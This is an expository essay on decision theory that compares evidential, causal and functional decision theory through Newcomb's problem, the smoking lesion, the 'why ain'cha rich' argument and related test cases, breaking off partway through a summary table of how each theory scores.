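# Choosing Between Decision Theories by Test Cases, and the Scenarios Built to Defeat Any of Them

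## What is a decision theory, and why do test cases matter so much?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it. A decision theory is a proposed rule that takes a description of a choice, plus the agent's beliefs and values, and returns the options the agent may rationally take. There are several such rules, and half a century of argument has not settled which is correct.

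Much of that argument relies on a short list of thought experiments. A philosopher describes an imaginary choice, works out what each theory recommends, and counts the result for one theory and against another. Such a list is a test set. Most of the scenarios are strange, such as one involving a mind-reader and two boxes. Philosophers use them because the rival theories are very much alike.

### Expected utility and three ways to compute it

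The theories start from expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing adds 100 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 50% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, compared with 50 for not studying, so he should study.

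The student might try to talk himself out of it. If he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted too. His mistake is to forget that studying changes the chance of passing. The probabilities have to depend on the act, and so the general formula, summed over the possible outcomes *o* of an act *a*, is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The dispute is about what "if" means. In the formulas below, A is the agent's act and V is the utility of the resulting outcome.

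**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent picks the act with the highest

E[V | A = a]

which is the value she would expect on learning that she had done *a*. EDT holds fixed only what the agent has already observed, so every correlation between her act and the rest of the world carries over into the sum.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** reads the "if" as a question about effects. The agent picks the act with the highest

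E[V | do(A = a)]

where "do", an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causal models, means: set the act to *a*, recompute whatever the act causes, and leave the rest alone. CDT holds fixed everything that the act does not cause, which includes the whole of the past. David Lewis gave an older version, Σ P(K) × U(K and a), in which each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on her act. The probabilities of the K's stay the same whichever act she considers. The two versions give the same advice in the cases below.

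**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that the agent should pick the act with the highest

E[V | do(F = a)]

where F is the output of her own decision procedure, given what she believes and has observed. FDT holds fixed everything that does not depend on that output, and lets the rest vary, including the behaviour of anyone who runs or accurately predicts the same procedure. Their analogy is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither display causes the other, yet it makes little sense to imagine one of them showing 7336 and the other, also working properly, showing something else. A good prediction of a choice stands to the choice as one calculator stands to the other.

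This idea requires the agent to have a map of what depends on her procedure's output, and to imagine that output being different from what it is, which is like imagining that a false sum is true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to draw such a map in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

FDT has two close relatives, timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had already treated the decision-maker as a computation whose result can appear in several places at once. UDT, which Wei Dai first sketched in the 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, later went further by choosing a whole policy as judged before any observation. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the procedure: the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from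 observations to acts, picks the best one, and does whatever that mapping assigns to what she observes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and otherwise left that box empty. The predictor has now gone, and the agent knows all of this except the forecast.

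| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Treat dollars as utility. An EDT agent asks what each choice would indicate about the box:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. A CDT agent notes that the box is already full or already empty, and that her choice can't change which. If *p* is her probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. An FDT agent gets the same two figures as the EDT agent, but her reasoning is different. When she imagines her decision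 procedure producing "two-box", she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, so she takes one box.

EDT and CDT recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that if the predictor has accuracy R, EDT values one-boxing at R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher value when R exceeds 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at 60% accuracy. Neal defends two-boxing in every version that present technology could realise, but thinks many people would still take one box at that accuracy.

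The case works only if the accuracy figure applies to the agent herself, given everything she knows. Neal discusses a published vignette in which the contestant is a philosophy graduate student. The predictor asked her only whether she was one, and her classmates plainly favour taking both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. EDT then recommends two-boxing as well, so this one careless detail stops the case from separating the theories it was written to separate.

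People tend to find the answer to the problem obvious, but they disagree about what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

### The smoking lesion

Newcomb's problem, taken alone, seems to favor EDT, because agents who follow it tend to get the million dollars. The standard reply is the smoking lesion, a case set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and the cancer. Of the people who have the lesion, 99% develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of those who don't. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. Smoking would give her $1,000 worth of pleasure, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000 to her.

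Allan Gibbard and William Harper pointed out in 1978 that this case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Smoking corresponds to two-boxing, and being free of the cancer corresponds to the box being full. A simple EDT agent who treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she abstains. To most philosophers this looks like a mistake, since abstaining does nothing for her health. Lewis called this kind of reasoning an irrational policy of managing the news. A CDT agent reasons that her chance of cancer is the same either way, so she smokes.

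Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke, or one-box and refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and their FDT agent one-boxes and smokes. They argue that a predictor models the agent's reasoning and a lesion does not, so the forecast depends on what her decision procedure outputs, while the cancer does not. They imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, offered before the predictor has made its forecast, and one never to smoke, offered before any cancer has spread. She would gladly accept the first and refuse the second. This shows a difference between the two cases that even a causal theorist must recognise, but not that the difference still matters once the boxes are in place, which is where CDT and FDT disagree.

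EDT can be defended too, with an argument that Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s, known as the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice that desire, or "tickle". Once she has, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Among people who feel the tickle, smokers and abstainers have the same rate of cancer, so EDT also permits her to smoke. But the same reasoning, applied to whatever the predictor detected, makes EDT recommend taking both boxes, which is unwelcome to anyone who liked EDT for its one-boxing. Critics such as Lewis replied that some agents do not know their own desires that well, and that a decision theory should recommend good choices for them as well.

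Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the simple EDT agent abstains from smoking only if she doesn't know her own tastes and lives among people who choose by some other method. In a population of such EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation to worry about. They advise philosophers to abandon the case. People still use it mainly because it is the shortest way to show what worries them about EDT.

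### Why the cases carry so much weight

Outside such scenarios the theories hardly ever disagree. Suppose that everything correlated with an agent's act is correlated with it because the act causes it. Then

E[V | A = a] = E[V | do(A = a)] = E[V | do(F = a)]

and all three theories give the same advice. The student with the exam is in this position, and so is nearly anyone choosing a mortgage or a route to work. Watching how well the theories do in daily life would therefore tell us almost nothing about which is best. The formulas come apart only where something tracks the choice without being an effect of it, and a predictor is the cleanest way to arrange that.

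Philosophers disagree about how rare such situations are. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has written that no real person has ever faced Newcomb's problem or ever will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that there are many realistic versions, including medical cases in which a condition and a habit share a cause, and dealings between people who know they think alike.

The usual tool for trying to choose between decision theories from first principles, without cases, is a representation theorem. Such a theorem starts from conditions on an agent's preferences, for instance that if she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she prefers *x* to *z*. It shows that any agent who meets the conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. James Joyce proved a very general one in 1999. It yields EDT or CDT depending on how one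 interprets the probabilities in the formula, and the axioms don't settle the interpretation, so an agent can accept all of them and still not know how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. Joyce wrote that decision theories should be seen as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theorem covers FDT too.

Appealing to the principle of dominance also restates the disagreement, because each theory has its own version of the principle. Dominance tells an agent to avoid an option if another is sometimes better and never worse, but which options meet that test depends on what she holds fixed. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing dominates if she holds the contents of the box fixed, but not if she holds fixed the link between her procedure and the forecast.

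Some philosophers still look for an abstract property that only one theory has. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2024 argument by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information, the idea that an agent should never want to avoid free evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares claim much the same advantage for FDT. Such arguments may eventually settle some questions, but so far most people in the debate still judge theories mainly by test cases.

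### Verdict scoring and payoff scoring

Suppose two philosophers agree on the scenario and on what each theory recommends in it. They can still mark the result differently.

Verdict scoring judges a decision theory by whether its advice seems right. Wedgwood (2011) uses it in *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*. He finds it plain that two-boxing is rational, and counts EDT's contrary advice against it. He then considers a case from Andy Egan. An agent would like a world without psychopaths and has a button that kills them all, but she is nearly certain that only a psychopath would press it, and she does not want to die. Wedgwood assigns +10 to pressing if she is not a psychopath, −90 to pressing if she is, and 0 to leaving the button alone. With these figures, CDT recommends pressing whenever her prior probability of being a psychopath is below 0.1. Wedgwood finds this crazy, so he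 counts it against CDT and proposes his own decision theory, "Benchmark Theory", named for the reference value against which it measures each option. He never counts what the followers of each theory would earn. His evidence is his judgement about the cases, and he reports that other philosophers he asked did not share his judgement about one of them.

Payoff scoring judges a theory by what its followers receive. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer it, partly because they distrust intuitions that shift with the wording of a story. It looks more objective only once someone has said exactly what is being measured. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors on both sides seldom do this. They write that a theory "has it right" or outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes imagining a policy-maker who could make a whole population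 follow theory *d*, and scoring *d* by the average utility that would result.

In Newcomb's problem, which theory does better by this measure depends on how the predictor works. Assume that EDT followers one-box and CDT followers two-box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the population moves from EDT to CDT. CDT then earns more if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001. So EDT earns more if the predictor picks up on people's decision theories even slightly, while CDT earns more if the predictor relies only on traits that a change of theory would not affect, such as age or schooling. People usually describe the problem without specifying which kind of predictor it involves.

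In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) traces the disagreement to the design of the experiment. If the experiment holds the forecast fixed and varies only the act, two-boxers finish $1,000 richer than one-boxers. If it instead varies the theory people follow and lets an accurate predictor respond to each group, one-boxers tend to finish with a million dollars. Both results are correct answers to different questions. In the smoking lesion, the two designs give the same result because neither the act nor the theory affects who gets cancer, so abstainers only miss the pleasure of smoking.

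The two kinds of scoring agree for most people on smoking, but they conflict for a causal theorist who grants that two-boxers usually go home with less money and still insists that they chose correctly. The argument from riches concerns whether those smaller winnings count against CDT, and the answer depends partly on whether the predictor's game is fair.

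## Does earning more show that a decision theory is better?

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually go home with a million dollars, and people who take both usually go home with a thousand. By 1981 one-boxers were taunting their opponents with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and the argument behind the taunt has kept that name. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price published in 2012. Slightly reworded, it runs:

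1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everybody can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.
5. So it is rational to take one box, whatever CDT recommends.

A causal theorist can accept the first four lines and deny that the fifth follows. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the fifth can't rest on a rule that rational people choose whatever has the highest average return. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the average return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These are the figures EDT calculates, so the rule is just EDT. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. On this version, one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed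 to be that they choose more rationally.

### Were the one-boxers just offered more money?

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard reply in 1978, and David Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. One-boxers are richer because they had more money in front of them, and they would have been richer still if they had taken all of it. Joyce's version of the problem, which Greene quotes, makes this reply hard to reject. A rich psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand dollars. He warns her that he predicted her answer on Friday, and that he paid a million dollars into her account if he expected her to refuse. Her answer can't change whether he made that payment, so refusing will only leave her a thousand dollars poorer.

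People sometimes shorten the reply to "the predictor rewards irrationality". Greene thinks this is false if taken literally. The predictor pays people whom it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and a game that paid people for expected irrationality would be different. He reads Gibbard, Harper and Lewis as claiming only that the act the predictor rewards happens to be irrational. That defence is weaker because it assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is what the two sides disagree about. Greene advises causal theorists to admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off and to claim nothing more.

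Wells makes the point better with a game he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer looks at the agent the day before and puts the million in the opaque box if she has blue eyes. Blue has blue eyes and always takes one box, while Green has green eyes and always takes both. They play every month, and Blue makes about a million each time while Green makes a thousand. Nobody would conclude that Blue is right to leave the thousand behind. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might work from a brain scan, using some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers lack. Wells argues that this predictor favours people with that property just as the observer favours people with blue eyes, so the winnings don't show who chose well. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner at which he offers known supporters of CDT a five-star menu, and known supporters of EDT a choice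 between rotten rat meat and stale bread.

The comparison with eye colour is imperfect, because changing her mind about decision theory wouldn't change an agent's eye colour but might well change the result of her brain scan. For Wells this makes no difference, since the scan is over by the time the agent chooses, and its result is then as far outside her control as her eye colour. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which theory to adopt before the scan.

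Gibbard and Harper also tried to show that the argument from riches counts against EDT as well as CDT. In a version where the agent can see into both boxes, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both, and people who leave the visible thousand behind tend to end up richer than people who follow either theory. Ahmed answers that we should compare only people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. An agent who sees a full box and an agent who sees an empty one have different evidence, so they face different choices. In the original problem, a one-boxer and a two-boxer have the same evidence, so he thinks comparing them is fair. Ahmed therefore judges whether two people are in the same position by what they know, while Wells and Lewis judge it by what is in the boxes.

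Neal defends CDT differently, arguing that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, as functionalists believe, the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice might then determine the forecast, so CDT also recommends one-boxing, and its followers get the million. This helps CDT only when the predictor is nearly perfect. If a predictor is 60% accurate without simulating anyone, one-boxers still average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000.

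### Games in which evidential agents end up poorer

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) looked for a similar taunt that causal theorists could use against evidential theorists, and decided that none could exist. He imagined a predictor who announces a large reward for people it expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. An agent who believes the announcement has excellent evidence that this choice goes with getting rich. EDT therefore recommends the choice it was supposed to condemn, so the story contradicts itself.

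Frank Arntzenius proposed a less direct case in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 instead of $1, and if she is going to lose, it loses her $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, which loses her 70 cents a game on average. Arntzenius argued that a CDT agent would always bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents a game.

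Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, call this example "subtly incoherent". Wells agrees that it fails, and explains that it mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, the agent expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, but EDT recommends that bet only afterwards. At that point, people who back the Red Sox do better than others who heard the same prediction. Wells adds that a self-aware CDT agent couldn't stick to the Yankees, because if she hears that she will lose and is sure that she will back the Yankees, she can infer that the Red Sox will win.

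Wells therefore built a game of his own, in which a coin determines the prize before the predictor arrives. He calls it Newcomb Coin Toss. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill in a box. The agent must accept the box, but she may choose between taking it for free and paying $3,000 for it. A predictor, having forecast which she will do, then sets a light:

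- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, the light goes on.
- If the box holds the bill and the predictor expects her to pay, the light goes off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without seeing it.

With a perfect predictor, EDT gives these values, leaving out the fee:

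| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Once an EDT agent has seen whether the light is on, she prefers to pay for the box either way. Her choice is evidence about the forecast, and the forecast and the light together are evidence about the box. If the light is on and she pays, for example, the box must hold the cheque. Before she looks, she considers taking the box for free better by $3,000. If she can foresee all this, she pays the fee to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 a game on average. A CDT agent has no reason to pay the fee, takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000 a game. Both agents had the same even chance of the cheque, so Wells concludes that this time the winnings do reflect the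 quality of the choices.

An evidentialist might answer that the EDT agent would do fine if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind herself either, and she does better. Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, instead denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. Weatherson reads Ahmed as objecting that the two agents are in different situations when they decide about the fee, because one expects to use EDT later and the other CDT.

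Weatherson finds a similar difference in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer thinks the box in front of her is probably empty, and the one-boxer thinks hers is probably full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original taunt is unfair too. An evidentialist could try to distinguish beliefs about a later choice from beliefs about the present one, but it isn't obvious why that distinction should matter here.

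### Counting only what the choice adds

A causal theorist who wants to link rationality to money has to say how they are linked. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) works towards an answer through a conversation after a game show between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe first suggests equalising their opportunities by asking how much Erica would have made from the boxes Chloe faced. Two-boxing always wins that comparison by $1,000.

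Erica objects with another game. A predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the contestant not to choose. Whichever door the contestant picks, she makes $20 on average and would have made $80 on average from the other one. Both choices therefore fail Chloe's test, although the contestant has to make one of them.

Chloe eventually settles on a different measure. She counts how much an option adds, compared with what the alternative would have brought in the same circumstances:

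value added by A = Σ P(K | A) × [V(A and K) − V(alternative and K)]

Here each K is a way the world might be that the agent can't affect, such as the box being full, and V is how much money she ends up with. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gains $1,000 relative to the alternative, and one-boxing loses $1,000. With a 90% accurate predictor, two-boxers have an average of $101,000 available and take all of it, while one-boxers have an average of $901,000 available and leave $1,000 behind. Chloe compares Erica to an heir whose fortune doesn't show that he invests wisely. In the door game, each choice loses $60 relative to the other, so neither is worse and both are permissible.

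Erica uses two envelopes to show a drawback of this measure. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking X brings $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have brought. Taking Y brings $20, but X would then have brought $90 on average, so taking Y gives up $70. Chloe's rule therefore recommends X, and its followers earn half as much as people who take Y. Chloe accepts this because she holds that only the wealth a choice creates counts in its favour.

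This position is consistent, but it won't persuade an evidentialist. Erica measures success by the quantity that EDT maximises, and Chloe by the quantity that her own version of CDT maximises, so each has chosen a measure by which her own theory can't lose.

Weatherson shows that followers of Gallow's theory can also beat EDT's followers on Erica's yardstick. In his game a fair coin lands, the agent sees it and announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who hasn't seen the coin tries to guess how it landed. The demon has already predicted her strategy, almost certainly correctly. If the strategy doesn't give the coin away, it guesses at random. After heads, Up is better for her whatever the demon does. After tails, her average payoffs are:

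| | Demon predicted Up after tails | Demon predicted Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Announce Up | 34 | 40 |
| Announce Down | 22 | 44 |

After tails, an EDT agent compares the outcomes in which the demon is right, 34 for Up and 44 for Down, so she announces Down. Her announcements therefore reveal how the coin landed. After heads the demon guesses correctly and she gets 40, whereas a demon guessing at random would have given her an even chance of 400. She averages 42 over the whole game. On Gallow's measure, Up adds 12 after tails and Down adds only 4, so an agent who follows his theory announces Up every time. Her announcements don't reveal the result of the toss, and she averages 127.

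If the payoff of 400 were 50 instead, the EDT agent would earn more, 42 to 39.5, even though both agents would make the same choices as before. That payoff is available only after heads, when the two theories agree. It is irrelevant to the choice after tails, where they differ, yet it determines which theory's followers are richer. Weatherson thinks this means that defenders of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches, but he doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct.

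### Changing the act or changing the theory

Greene considers these arguments over expected utility a distraction. He wants decision theorists to work like pharmacologists, who vary the treatment and observe the effect on the disease. He argued that in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns more if the experimenter varies the act, and one-boxing earns more if she varies the theory. Getting either result requires adding to Nozick's original description, which specifies only the agent's state of mind, enormous confidence in the predictor. That confidence might be misplaced, so the description doesn't settle who gets rich. Greene therefore stipulates that the agent's beliefs match the real chances, and then deduces the average payoffs.

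Greene wants to find out which theories succeed and look for their foundations afterwards, an attitude he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same one. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either, and players who pick at random match half the time. Most people say heads, so they match more often. Schelling thought that a rule that succeeds like this is rational, however one explains it. In his dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene had already described practical rationality as a kind of reliability, meaning that rational decisions reliably produce what we value, given what the agent believes.

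Greene varies theories rather than acts because he thinks that if two people have the same goals, abilities and luck, and both have accurate beliefs, it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse. A causal theorist who thinks decision theory is about acts can accept this oddity, and Greene has no further argument that would force her to change her view. He does think that anyone who finds the taunt at all persuasive is already thinking about theories.

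Even so, he does not think that the taunt supports EDT. An EDT agent gets rich in Newcomb's problem only because she can't see into the opaque box. If she can see inside, she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, and both tend to end up poor. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its followers get rich in both versions and also do well elsewhere, and EDT fails that test. An evidentialist could instead run an experiment that lets the forecast vary with the act and records how much one-boxers and two-boxers make. This favours one-boxing when the box is closed, but it measures a correlation rather than an effect. Unless some form of the tickle defence works, it will also favour giving up smoking in the smoking lesion, where abstaining does the agent no good.

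Greene has not found a satisfactory success-first theory among the older candidates either:

- David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out whatever plan had the highest expected utility at an earlier time. He didn't say which time, and the answer changes depending on whether it falls before or after the forecast.
- Edward McClennen's agents stick to resolutions that they actually made. An agent who first hears of the predictor after the forecast has made no resolution, so she two-boxes.
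- Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy that they would have chosen on the basis of their initial beliefs, before any evidence. If they judge strategies evidentially, they give up smoking. If they judge causally, their choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how likely they would have thought it, with no evidence at all, that the forecast was still to come.

He suggests that FDT might solve this last difficulty, since it doesn't depend on when the forecast happened, but he leaves the question open.

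Greene's experiment is limited because it starts when an agent could adopt a theory, and some predictors make their forecast before the agent is born. Her theory can't affect such a forecast, and Greene holds that we would then be testing whatever produced the agent, not her decision theory. So even on the success-first view, one-boxing wins only if the agent's theory could have influenced the predictor.

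### Making everybody follow the same theory

How much influence does it take? Sjölander answers with a formula. He writes E(U(*d*)) for the average utility when his policy-maker makes everybody follow theory *d*. Let *x* be the small prize in Newcomb's problem and *z* the large one. Then:

E(U(*d*)) = *x* × P(agent two-boxes under *d*) + *z* × [1 − P(predictor forecasts two-boxing under *d*)]

CDT's followers always take both boxes, so they always collect *x*. EDT's followers never do, provided that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

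E(U(CDT)) − E(U(EDT)) = *x* − *z* × Δ

where Δ is again the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when everybody switches from EDT to CDT. CDT scores higher only if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.1 percentage points with the usual prizes. If the predictor would forecast two-boxing for 50% of the population under EDT, then CDT wins only if the figure under CDT stays below 50.1%.

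The predictor's track record does not determine Δ. A predictor who looked only at age or schooling might be very accurate, if those happened to correlate with how people choose, and Δ would still be zero. One who studied eye movements or brain activity might notice a change of theory, and then EDT would probably win by a wide margin. This also answers the question about eye colour that Wells's Bluecomb raised, at least for someone who accepts Sjölander's measure. The predictor resembles the observer in Bluecomb if and only if a change of theory leaves the forecast the same.

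Sjölander also proves some general results by assuming that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their own theory requires them to calculate, and that a theory affects an agent's utility only through the act it leads her to choose. Under these assumptions, CDT never scores lower than EDT. Within each theory, all followers have the same correct beliefs about the population, so they all choose the same act. CDT's followers choose the act that brings the highest average utility when everybody does it, so no theory whose followers all choose the same act can score higher.

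Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption whenever the predictor can detect the agent's theory, because the theory then affects the forecast, and through it the money, independently of her act. The theorem applies to the smoking lesion, where the choice of theory has no such effect, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist might fairly add that the second assumption excludes the cases in which EDT was supposed to earn more.

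Sjölander proves a stronger result for his own proposal, personal decision theory (PDT). Under the same two assumptions, no theory scores higher than PDT. A PDT agent maximises her own expected utility, whereas EDT and CDT agents, as Sjölander defines them, maximise an average over the population. Suppose, for example, that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off abstaining, and that each person's better option has a utility of 1 and the worse option 0. CDT agents who know only the averages all smoke and score 0.6 on average, while PDT agents each choose their better option and score 1.

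Most of this advantage comes from the extra knowledge Sjölander gives PDT agents. His first assumption gives them the exact utility that each act would bring them personally, while CDT agents get only the population averages. An agent who knows this and takes the best option can hardly lose, and a CDT agent with the same knowledge would choose the same way. Sjölander himself suspects that some authors have had this personal reading of CDT in mind all along. In Newcomb's problem, such knowledge would include what is in the opaque box, and an agent who knew that would take both boxes under EDT too. The theorem is correct, but the comparison can't show which theory makes better use of its followers' knowledge, because one theory's followers know more.

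PDT and CDT get the same score in Newcomb's problem because both recommend two-boxing, and Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories the same way if they recommend the same act. He notes that a theory that recommends randomising might outscore them all. If the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, people who take both boxes 49% of the time would always find the million and would average $1,000,490. Pure one-boxers would make $1,000,000 and pure two-boxers $1,000.

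### What counts as winning?

In online discussions of rationality, people often suggest that we can skip these arguments and choose whichever decision theory wins. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, reply that "winning" offers very little guidance. On some readings of the word, a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational, while on others, the evaluator has picked an objective unrelated to what the agent ultimately wants, unless some substantive assumption connects the two. They think we also need principles that don't rest on performance. Their examples, from the theory of knowledge, are Occam's razor and the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

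Newcomb's problem illustrates both halves of the dilemma. If winning only means never choosing a dominated option, EDT and CDT both win, because each has its own version of dominance. If it means getting the highest score on Sjölander's measure, we can say which theory wins once we know Δ. But an agent facing the boxes wants money for herself, and doesn't particularly care about the average wealth of a population that thinks as she does. She would need a further reason to choose as the policy-maker would like her to.

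## How much does the ranking depend on the cases chosen?

Even if everyone agreed on what winning means, someone would still have to choose the test cases. EDT's followers do better than CDT's in Newcomb's problem but worse in the smoking lesion. Six more cases that come up often in the dispute over FDT divide the theories in other ways.

### Eight cases and what each theory does

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put in the million only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, but an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, by the same reasoning as in the original problem.

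XOR blackmail is named after the logical operation "exactly one of". The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor writes to ask for $1,000 and says it sends this letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

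Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper made famous, comes from a story about a man who flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death and finds that Death had an appointment with him there. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow, survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. She will die in either city, so EDT and FDT agents stay and save the $1,000. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so whichever city she expects to be in, she has a reason to choose the other.

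In mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, it will stop only if the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the agent to pay. She therefore blackmails CDT and EDT agents, who would pay, but not FDT agents, who would refuse.

In Egan's Psychopath Button case, which Wedgwood counted against CDT, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Under simple CDT, she should press it if she starts out confident that she isn't a psychopath, while under EDT she should not. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that FDT gives the same verdict as EDT. They take being a psychopath to be a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, which depends on one's decision procedure.

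William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* introduced Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in it if it expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it expected her to take Right, so the bomb is there. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns to death. She chooses Left because if her procedure recommends it, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and planted no bomb.

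| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both: $11,000 | takes one: $990,000 | takes one: $990,000 |
| Smoking lesion | smokes: $1,000 | abstains: $0 | smokes: $1,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | takes both: $11,000 | takes both: $11,000 | takes one if both are full: $990,010 |
| XOR blackmail | refuses: −$1,000,000*p* | pays: −$1,000,000*p* − $1,000(1 − *p*) | refuses: −$1,000,000*p* |
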